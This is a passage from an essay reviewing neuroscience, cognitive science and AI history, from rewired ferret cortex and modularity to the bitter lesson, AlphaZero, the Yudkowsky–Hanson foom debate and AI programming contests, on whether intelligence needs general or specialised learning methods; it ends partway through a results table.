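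Researchers can test this by sending a brain region input from the wrong sense. Signals from the eye normally reach the visual cortex through a relay deep in the brain, and signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through a neighbouring relay. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, Schneider showed in newborn hamsters that nerve fibres from the eye grow into unusual places after a surgeon destroys one of their normal targets. Later researchers also cut the fibres that carry touch or hearing to their relays, which left those relays open to fibres from the eye. Mriganka Sur's group cut the hearing fibres in ferrets within a day of birth. The surgeons did not touch the cortex, but the auditory cortex then developed with signals from the eye.

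The rewired auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex in several ways. Positions in the auditory cortex normally correspond to the pitch of a sound, but Roe, Pallas and colleagues, in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found a map of the visual field there instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found that the rewired cortex also had cells that respond to edges at a particular tilt, a speciality of visual cortex. The 42 cells they recorded were as selective as 48 cells from normal visual cortex. In both places, cells with the same preferred tilt sat together, and these groups met in pinwheel patterns. But the rewired cortex had only about 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, against 4.5 in normal visual cortex, and its map was less regular. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less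 graceful organization".

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the group tested whether the ferrets saw with their auditory cortex or experienced light as a kind of noise. They rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the animals to go left when a light reached the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When a light reached the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light. They could also tell stripes of different widths apart through the rewired pathway, though less finely than through the normal one.

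In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept that the ferrets used the rewired region to detect light, because they largely stopped responding to light after researchers destroyed it. But the task only required detecting a light, which doesn't take a map of tilted edges. They argue that the auditory cortex applied an operation it already had to a new input, and they think this is typical. In mice that had lost the patch of cortex for one whisker, for example, neighbouring cells did not switch to that whisker. Cells that had always responded to it became more responsive, but only after researchers had plucked the other whiskers.

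This is a good argument against the idea that any piece of cortex can take on any job, but it is weaker against Mountcastle's view. If hearing and vision already share an operation, the auditory cortex doesn't need to learn a new one, and Sur's group suggested much the same explanation. The more serious limit is that the experiments concern early processing in two senses, both of which have to pick out patterns in a stream of signals. No such experiment has shown that the circuit for seeing edges would also learn to plan a journey. The cortex also contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and most of the others are in the cerebellum, which has a quite different layout.

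### Skills too new for evolution

Evolution can't have prepared people specifically for fields that didn't exist until recently. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and mathematicians proved the critic's six theorems within the past century or so. Understanding the index of a differential equation didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children. Yet some people learn this material, and they also learn to drive and fill in tax returns.

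In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians while they judged statements in algebra, analysis, topology and geometry. All four fields activated largely the same regions, which overlapped with the ones people use for numbers and simple sums. Mathematicians therefore appear to extend an older sense of number and space rather than develop a separate brain system for each field. This may be why some kinds of problem come to people much more easily than others.

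Reading also complicates the usual evidence for specialised brain regions. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* points out that even an effortless task such as recognising objects can depend on a special region, and that damage to Broca's area causes different language difficulties from damage to Wernicke's area. But literate people also have a region that responds strongly to written words, and damage to it can leave them unable to read fluently. That region can't have evolved for reading, so a specialised region in an adult may be the product of a general learning process. However, the reading region is in roughly the same place in readers of very different scripts, which suggests that the tissue there was already suited to the task.

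People also rarely learn new fields alone. A student of topology has textbooks, exercises and a teacher who has planned the order of the lessons. This looks much like the preparation AI developers do for a model. Humans count as general learners mainly because some people have worked without such help, including those who wrote the first textbooks.

### The case for many parts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception and language rely on modules, which are fast, automatic systems that each handle one kind of input and can't use most of what a person knows. In a well-known illusion, two lines look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has the arrowheads reversed, and they still look unequal after you measure them and know they're equal. Fodor did not think that reasoning works like this, because a person deciding what to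 believe may need any fact at all. A fact from botany can turn out to matter in astronomy. So Fodor's modules give little support to the idea that people prove theorems with separate mental tools for each field.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, extended modularity to reasoning and compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. Their best-known evidence uses a puzzle with four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get it wrong. But if the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly check the beer drinker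 and the 16-year-old. The two puzzles have the same logical form. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats.

Dan Sperber and colleagues later reworded rules that had nothing to do with cheating so that it was easier to see what would break them, and many more people found the answer. This makes a special cheat detector less necessary as an explanation. Cosmides and Tooby also argued more generally that a learner with no built-in preferences has too many possibilities to consider, a problem similar to the one with Levin's search through all programs. They added that some lessons, such as that the children of siblings are more often sickly, can't be learned by trial and error within one life. These arguments show that people need some kind of built-in guidance, but not that they need a separate reasoning system for each problem.

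Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought the search for a single principle was a mistake. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as many simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent starts the tower, another adds blocks and a third determines when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky held that intelligence comes from the variety of these agents and the ways they control one another. His book is more a rich set of proposals than a tested theory, and it's hard to say what observation would refute it.

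Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean made a more specific proposal in *The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014). They observed that after decades of looking for one standard cortical circuit, researchers still disagreed about what it computes and whether it exists. They suggested that the cortex instead has a range of elementary operations, like the instruction set of a computer chip, which regions combine in different ways. These would include holding an item in memory, putting actions in order and routing signals. The cortex could still look uniform, because small differences in wiring can make similar circuits do different things.

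The size of the human genome is consistent with the mind using either one general learning method or many specialised ones. The genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has on the order of 10^14 connections. Genes can't specify these one by one, so most of what an adult knows has to come from learning. But 750 megabytes could hold instructions for many specialised ways of learning.

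Even if Minsky was right that the human mind has many special parts, engineers might not have to build AI part by part. Evolution produced those parts by mutation and selection, which use no knowledge of vision or language. A general method can therefore produce such a mind, although evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do so.

### What LeCun and Hassabis disagree about

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both sides. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, where playing well by brute force requires keeping track of a branching tree of possible moves, and people lack the memory to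 do this. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means following roughly two trillion lines of play. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he added that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory), because its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought the same of the large models behind current AI. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented it, and that Magnus Carlsen could play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting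 and gathering.

LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a minute fraction of possible problems. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose you want to sort pictures, each made of 50 black or white dots, into two piles. There are 2^50 such pictures, about 1.13 × 10^15, and each could go in either pile, so there are 2^(2^50) ways to sort them. A brain whose settings fit into 10^15 bits, which is a generous estimate, could represent fewer than one in 2^(10^14) of these ways.

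However, nearly all of these ways are pure noise, so no learner could master them. People's inability to learn them therefore doesn't show whether chemistry and law need different ways of learning. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. Levin's search is also general if time and memory are unlimited, but it's useless in practice.

LeCun and Hassabis were partly talking about something other than a general way of learning. Carlsen's losses to a cheap computer show that people are not equally good at everything, but they don't tell us whether he learned chess by the same process as he learned to read. The evidence from the ferrets, the mathematicians and the card puzzles does bear on that process. Taken together, it suggests that people have a broad ability to learn, with strong built-in leanings, but leaves open how many mechanisms it involves. LeCun seems to value this ability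 as much as Hassabis does. The Decoder later reported him describing real intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. The two also agreed that the AI of the day was far from human-level intelligence, according to Fortune's (2026) report from Davos in January.

### Specialists from a general method

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. Such a system can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, since a list of skills to test would never end.

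Their case for specialisation rests mainly on limited resources. They argue that a system that spends its whole capacity on one task should beat a system that divides the same capacity among many, and that training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them. They cite AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins, and doubt that an AI that also folds laundry would predict them as well. They also count it as specialisation when an apparently general model uses different subsets of its parameters for different queries.

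The argument from limited resources is convincing only if the tasks have little in common. If they share structure, capacity used for one also serves the others, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on related tasks together can help. They offer examples and analogies with biology and markets but no experiment of their own, so they don't show how large each effect is.

They also accept the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which scale with computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. They argue that this is compatible with specialisation, because focusing a system on one field is different from building in knowledge of that field. As computation grows, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they expect the system to still do better if it works on nothing else.

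In terms of the theorem comparison, they reject the general system but keep the general method. They ask for something close to a general learner, although they object to the word "general" and doubt that any single architecture will be enough. Their future could contain thousands of narrow AIs and still fit the piecemeal view poorly, because each new specialist would take people less work to build than the last. The critic's view would hold only if building the protein-folding system brought its builders almost no closer to one that folds laundry.

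## Have general learning methods replaced hand-built ones?

If each new specialist system takes people less work to build than the last, the history of AI should show it. That history begins with an attempt to do without specialist systems. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon started work on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve puzzles, prove logical theorems and do much else with one procedure.

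The procedure, means-ends analysis, compares the current situation with the goal, picks the most important difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. He is some distance from the school, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so he has to get one from a repair shop, and so on.

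For each kind of problem, someone first had to describe to the program the objects, the possible actions and which actions reduce which differences. By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had done this for eleven kinds, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simple integrals, but all the problems were small. Larger problems had too many combinations of steps to try, and the program had no knowledge of the field to narrow them down.

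### Expert systems and Cyc

Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford concluded that a program's knowledge of its field matters much more than how it reasons. They built expert systems, which apply rules that programmers collect from specialists. MYCIN, from the 1970s, had several hundred rules about bacterial infections, of the form "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, then this organism is a likely cause". In a 1979 blind comparison, outside experts rated its treatment choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists.

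MYCIN's builders also took out the medical rules and offered the empty program to people in other fields, who filled it with rules about subjects such as lung disease. This is a strong example for the critic of 2013, because the empty program was general but filling it was harder than building it. Getting rules out of specialists by interview took months or years, and rules about infections were little use for lung disease.

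Douglas Lenat hoped to do most of this work once, for every field. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people write down everyday knowledge as logical statements, such as "Bob works as an engineer", so that other programs can reason with it. He had written Eurisko, a program that devised its own rules of thumb, and had decided that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of an old debate about AI, the company behind Cyc claims 25 million such statements. The company still has customers, partly because people can check each step of Cyc's reasoning. But today's leading AI systems use nothing from Cyc and learn everyday facts from ordinary text.

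### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why such projects lose. Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described a pattern he saw throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a system. They find this satisfying, and it helps at first. Progress then stalls, and somebody overtakes them with a method that can use far more computation. Sutton named search and learning as two kinds of method that can use almost any amount of computation.

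Sutton's reasoning is mainly economic. A researcher with a three-year project has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so building in knowledge of the field is one of the few ways to improve results. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. A simple method that improves with computation eventually outperforms a clever one that doesn't. Sutton added that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale.

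He supported this with four cases:

- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and Deep Blue's victory by massive search in 1997 dismayed them.
- **Go.** Researchers spent decades trying to avoid search by using knowledge of the game. Programs that combined search with learning from their own games made that work irrelevant.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won, and neural networks later replaced them with even less human knowledge and even more data.
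- **Vision.** Programmers used to write detectors for edges and other features by hand. Neural networks now learn better detectors from examples.

The chess case is less clear than Sutton made it seem, because by 1997 search had made only some human knowledge of chess unnecessary. Deep Blue's builders put a lot of chess knowledge into it, and this remained normal for two more decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, the champion program of 2016. Stockfish scored positions by features that people had chosen, including pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces, and it used a tuned book of openings.

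All four cases also come from fields where success is easy to score and computers can generate or collect many examples. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* adds language models, which have displaced systems built on linguistic rules. Language is a much broader field than chess, but language models also depend on an enormous supply of examples.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that people had moved their work elsewhere, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave that work out. For example, the networks that label photographs use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of a picture, so they treat a cat in the corner the same as a cat in the middle. People built this in, and a network that had to learn it from examples would need many orders of magnitude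 more computation.

Brooks gave a stop sign as an example of what networks still lacked. A network for self-driving cars read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit after someone stuck a few pieces of tape on it. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Researchers could try to teach this with more labelled photographs, but then people would be putting their knowledge into the labels. He added that for most problems, somebody also has to design a suitable network and course of training.

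Brooks was right that this work exists, but only some of it supports the piecemeal view. Labels for road signs are useless for X-rays, so people have to make new ones for each field. Researchers designed convolution only once, however, and then used it for photographs, X-rays and Go. Brooks's warning that slower progress in chips would make Sutton's approach impractical was less accurate. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the computation used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months from 2012 into 2020, which was possible because companies bought many more chips.

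### What DeepMind took out of AlphaGo

DeepMind's board game programs are a good test of both arguments because the researchers listed the human knowledge that went into them. Go was the hardest classic game for computers because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody had found good hand-written rules for judging who is ahead.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo. The researchers trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to imitate human players, and it learned to predict 57% of expert moves. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned from these games to estimate who would win from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to decide which lines of play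 to explore. It also played out many lines to the end with a much faster and cruder program, which relied on small patterns of stones that people had selected.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four to one. AlphaGo still benefited from human games at that point. The network that only imitated people was the weaker player by itself, but it worked better inside AlphaGo's search, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

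AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, had no human games to imitate, no hand-picked features and no fast program for finishing games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a single network whose settings were random. It learned by repeating three steps:

1. Before each move, the program explores the possible continuations 1,600 times, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that it has rarely tried.
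2. It chooses among the moves that it explored most, and plays both sides until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the proportions from the search, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.

The adjustment makes the following quantity smaller, apart from a term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

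Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, p is the probability it gives to each move, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each and forecasts 0.2, three quarters of the search goes to the first move, and the program wins. The term for the forecast is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the term for the moves is 0.69. The second term would have been 0.56 if the network had given the moves 75% and 25%, so training pushes the probabilities toward those values. Looking ahead nearly always gives better moves than the network's first guess, so the network can learn from a slightly better player.

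After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGo Master, used the same learning method but started from human games and kept the hand-picked features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Unless the two programs differed in some other important way, the human knowledge in Master made it weaker.

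People still gave AlphaGo Zero some knowledge of Go: the rules, a precise scoring method, a network laid out as a 19 × 19 grid, and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. They had also designed the network well. Using a newer type of network, called a residual network, added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Combining the two older networks into one added about 600 more. Brooks could fairly credit these gains to human ingenuity, but residual networks came from research on recognising photographs. Work on one problem had helped a great deal with a very different one, which we would not expect from the comparison with unrelated theorems.

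### The same method for chess and video games

With AlphaZero, Silver and colleagues applied the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go. They removed the rotations and reflections, which are not valid in chess. They used the same settings for all three games, except that they scaled random exploration to the usual number of legal moves. They still supplied the rules, an encoding of the board and moves, and a maximum game length.

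AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the champion program, and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had played without its opening book and with an unusually rigid time limit. DeepMind responded in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a championship's, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

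The next program, MuZero, looked ahead using a model it had learned instead of the game's rules (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a possible move, and predicts the reward and a new list. A third uses a list to predict the best next moves and the likely outcome. The lists must lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and outcomes, but they don't have to describe the real board. MuZero still received the legal moves for the actual position, but not for the later positions it considered when looking ahead.

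MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and was slightly better at Go. The same algorithm also learned to play 57 Atari video games from only the screen and the score. Its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, and it beat the best previous method in 42 of the 57 games.

Together, these programs resolve the 2013 comparison for board games. To add a new game, people had to describe its rules and encode the board, but they didn't need to understand its strategy, so each extra game now took very little human labour. Even the choice of encoding mattered little. When Silver and colleagues replaced their careful scheme for chess and shogi moves with a plain list, the result was almost the same and training was only slightly slower.

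Although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the copy trained on Go couldn't play chess. MuZero also started afresh for each game. Learning a game took a huge amount of practice. AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess, and MuZero used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about ten years of continuous play. A version designed to need less data used 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of play. A program can get this much practice in a game that runs on a computer, but nobody can simulate the work of a tax lawyer or a nurse that fast.

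### One network for many tasks, or one recipe

In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It had learned 604 tasks, and on more than 450 of them it reached at least half the score of an expert. Gato learned by imitation, and for most of the games and control tasks DeepMind had first trained a separate specialist and recorded what it did. Adding a task required demonstrations of it, so we can infer little from Gato's breadth about how much work the next skill would take.

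DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is nearly the opposite. It learns to predict the consequences of its actions, then improves by training on sequences it has predicted. Hafner's team trained it separately for each of more than 150 tasks, from robot control to video games, but used the same settings every time. Earlier methods often needed a specialist to retune them for each new kind of task, partly because rewards could be a thousand times larger in one game than in another. DreamerV3 rescales rewards automatically, and without retuning it did better than methods that researchers had tuned for particular groups of tasks.

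It was also the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Players have to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep underground, so random actions almost never produce a diamond. People had made this easier by rewarding the program for each of twelve milestones. Those rewards are domain-specific tuning, but far less than a hand-written plan for finding diamonds would need.

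### What AlphaGo Zero proved

AlphaGo Zero restarted an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-written the paper behind the 2013 thread, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected AI to advance as many companies gradually accumulated knowledge and components. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the design of a mind could matter much more.

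In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that if accumulated knowledge were the main obstacle to rapid progress, a program that discarded centuries of human Go theory should have become worse, but it became better. He also pointed out that one laboratory had pulled far ahead without depending on a market of specialised components. In only about two years, professionals went from not fearing Go programs to having no hope of beating them. That was faster than Yudkowsky had expected, and he had lost money betting against it.

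He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed world in which a program can practise against itself. He thought this made the result more significant, because AI was expected to progress slowly and field by field even after it reached human generality, but AlphaGo Zero had improved very fast without that generality.

Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms order lists of any kind, and linear regression makes better predictions than people do in many fields. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool to this collection, which Hanson had never claimed was complete. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He expected any AI that could do most of the work in an economy to need such combinations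 too. He said we should judge how complex such a system has to be by looking at the strongest broad systems we have, such as the human brain, rather than at one narrow system that happens to be simple.

Hanson's reply is a good answer to the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, because success at Go doesn't show that a few tools would be enough for law, medicine and engineering. But he gave AlphaGo Zero too little weight. One commenter pointed out that earlier Go programs were the kind of complicated combination Hanson described, and that DeepMind improved on them by removing parts. The same type of network was also succeeding at image recognition and Atari games. Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would change his mind if AI systems kept gaining abilities over many years without becoming more complex. MuZero was later another example of this, since it played a wider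 range of games than AlphaZero with less information from people.

Yudkowsky's point about the single laboratory is also weaker than it looks, because DeepMind got its residual networks from image research and its search method from people who had worked on Go for a decade. Both components were general, though, and contained no knowledge of Go.

### Is progress in AI unusually lumpy?

Hanson argued more broadly that in most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He called innovation lumpy when a few large advances provide most of the gains. A single firm may get far ahead with one product, but an economy grows much more smoothly because it combines so many products. By this argument, a Go program is like one product, and a general AI would be more like an economy.

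He therefore thought that one striking success should not change anyone's estimate by much, just as we learn little from one large earthquake about how often large earthquakes happen. Two large advances in a row would impress him more. He also proposed testing whether AI advances are unusually lumpy by checking whether citations are unusually concentrated on a few AI papers. But researchers had already found that once citations are divided by the average for the field and year, their distribution looks nearly the same in most disciplines, and he expected the same of machine learning.

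Hanson himself noticed a weakness in the test. Researchers may cite the most important paper of the year in their field about the same number of times every year, however important it is, in which case citations would show how advances rank but not how large they are. He thought this unlikely. One of his readers pointed out a different problem, which is that steady improvements in the parts can produce a sudden jump in what the whole can do. In the first nuclear bomb, for example, each small design improvement added nothing to the explosion until all of them were in place, and then the yield went from zero to about 20,000 tons of TNT.

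Whether AI progress comes in large lumps is a separate question from whether it comes from general methods. A method that works in a hundred fields can improve through a thousand small steps, each of which helps in all hundred. If Hanson was right that progress comes mostly in small steps, one laboratory would struggle to get far ahead of the rest, but that would not mean each field needs its own work.

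### Whose predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the debates of 2008 to 2013 and looked for predictions that later events could confirm or refute. Its main verdicts were these:

| Yudkowsky's side of the question | Who did better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | Language models surpassed it without using its knowledge |
| AI systems will find it hard to share what they have learned | Hanson | People routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another |
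| Improvements to one AI project will do little for others | Hanson | Most projects now use similar networks, so a better design helps with speech, text and images alike |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson | Most progress after 2012 depended on far more compute |
| Human knowledge matters little if the design is right | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero did without it, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written |
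| A few deep insights will be enough | Hanson, on one reading | Developers described GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as the sum of many small improvements |

Overall, the review put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky later claimed to have predicted that simple designs work across many fields, but the review gave no verdict on this point because it found no clear statement of the prediction in the debates. Some readers disagreed. One thought it nearly impossible for two language models to exchange what they know, and sided with Yudkowsky on that question. Another gave both men equally clear credit, Yudkowsky for expecting very general designs and Hanson for expecting huge investment and large projects that sell to the whole world.

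The review also wrongly states that OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 needed human games to get started, as DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II did. OpenAI's program began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. People did help it in other ways, by rewarding useful steps such as earning gold and by scripting some of its purchases.

In 2008 AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky assumed that this would continue. Hanson expected them to settle on a few standard designs, and they did, so one improvement now spreads to many tasks. This is close to what the general-method view predicts, so Hanson's success here should not be counted as support for the piecemeal view. His belief that accumulated human knowledge is important gives that view more support, though language models learn most of this knowledge from large amounts of text, without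 anyone writing it down as rules for each field.

### Chess engines after AlphaZero

Chess is a useful check on the bitter lesson because a specialised program, Stockfish, has retaken the lead. Leela Chess Zero, an open copy of AlphaZero built by volunteers, won the main computer chess championship in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network to judge positions, and Stockfish won most of the major championships that followed. By early 2024 the developers had deleted the last of its hand-written rules for judging positions, which people had refined for more than a decade.

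Sutton was right about that part of the program. The other part, which decides which lines to search deeply and which to skip, is still full of chess-specific tricks. Volunteers propose changes to it, and a network of donated computers plays thousands of games to test each one. Silver and colleagues wrote that such search techniques would probably have made AlphaZero stronger too. Specialised work succeeds in chess because the game never changes, many people enjoy improving the programs, and small gains are easy to measure. Even so, the specialists borrowed Stockfish's type of network, which Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, and took much of its training data from Leela's games.

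General language models were far worse at chess than specialized engines when Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for them in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 won, and Magnus Carlsen guessed that it played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The best engines are rated above 3,500. Language models have improved greatly since then, so Carlsen's figure doesn't show how well they play in 2026, but the gap was enormous, and an engine can run on a laptop for almost nothing. A language model that can run software can match an engine without getting better at chess itself, by starting Stockfish and copying its moves.

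## Do general models beat models built for one field?

Chess engines beat language models easily, but the two kinds of program differ in almost everything, so their games don't show how much of the gap comes from work on chess. In most other fields, specialised systems are built much more like their general rivals. Developers typically take a general language model and train it further on one field, so researchers can measure what the extra training adds.

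### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a company trains a general model further on medical textbooks, and it then scores five points higher on an exam than a rival's general model. The textbooks may have added nothing, because the rival's model may have been weaker to start with. Comparing the medical model with its base model, the same model before the extra training, shows what the textbooks added. If the company built its system from scratch, it has no base model, and the closest equivalent is a general model that used the same amount of compute.

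Both models also need equally careful prompts. A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and rewording it or adding a few worked examples can change a score by several points. Researchers tend to spend more time on the prompt for their own model. The test questions should also be absent from both models' training data. The safest way to ensure this is to use questions written after the training ended.

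Cost matters as well as accuracy. A company that translates millions of product descriptions may prefer a model that makes slightly more mistakes and costs a thirtieth as much to run.

Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions, and they don't all test the same thing. Some compare a tuned model with its own base, which shows whether tuning for one field helps at all. Others compare it with the best general model available, which shows whether the tuning was worth doing, but the general model may win simply because its developers spent a hundred times as much.

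### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get three problems in each of two five-hour sessions. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, with partial credit for solving easier versions called subtasks. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI entered a specialised system called o1-ioi in 2024. According to the company's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its researchers started from o1, their general reasoning model at the time, and continued its reinforcement learning with hard programming problems. They also designed a strategy for the contest:

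1. Split each problem into its subtasks, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has made up, and group together those that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

Both the training and the strategy helped. On CodeForces, a programming contest website that gives competitors chess-style ratings, o1 reached 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, better than 98% of human competitors. At the IOI, o1-ioi finished in the middle of the field with 213 of 600 points, compared with the roughly 156 it would have earned by submitting 50 programs at random.

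OpenAI's next general model, o3, used no hand-designed contest strategy. It still reached a CodeForces rating of 2724, which is 510 points above o1-ioi and means it would finish ahead of o1-ioi in about 19 contests out of 20. On the same IOI problems it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The researchers had it write 1,024 programs per problem and simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. It often wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs, which did part of the job of o1-ioi's hand-designed strategy.

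The two systems did not compete on equal terms, so the result is weaker evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson than it appears. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and the version that attempted the IOI problems had also learned from newer data, although OpenAI checked that the data did not include those problems. The result also concerns only the contest strategy. OpenAI did not say how much of o3's reinforcement learning consisted of programming problems, and if the share was large, o3 was partly a specialist too.

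Hand-designed strategies soon returned. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, took gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and reached the gold-medal level on the IOI 2025 problems by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. The same NVIDIA team then measured what specialised training adds. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, collected 22,000 contest problems, had another company's general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out solutions with reasoning, and trained two of NVIDIA's own models on them. These are the average scores on IOI 2025 with a single attempt at each problem:

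| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano (uses 3 billion parameters at a time) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
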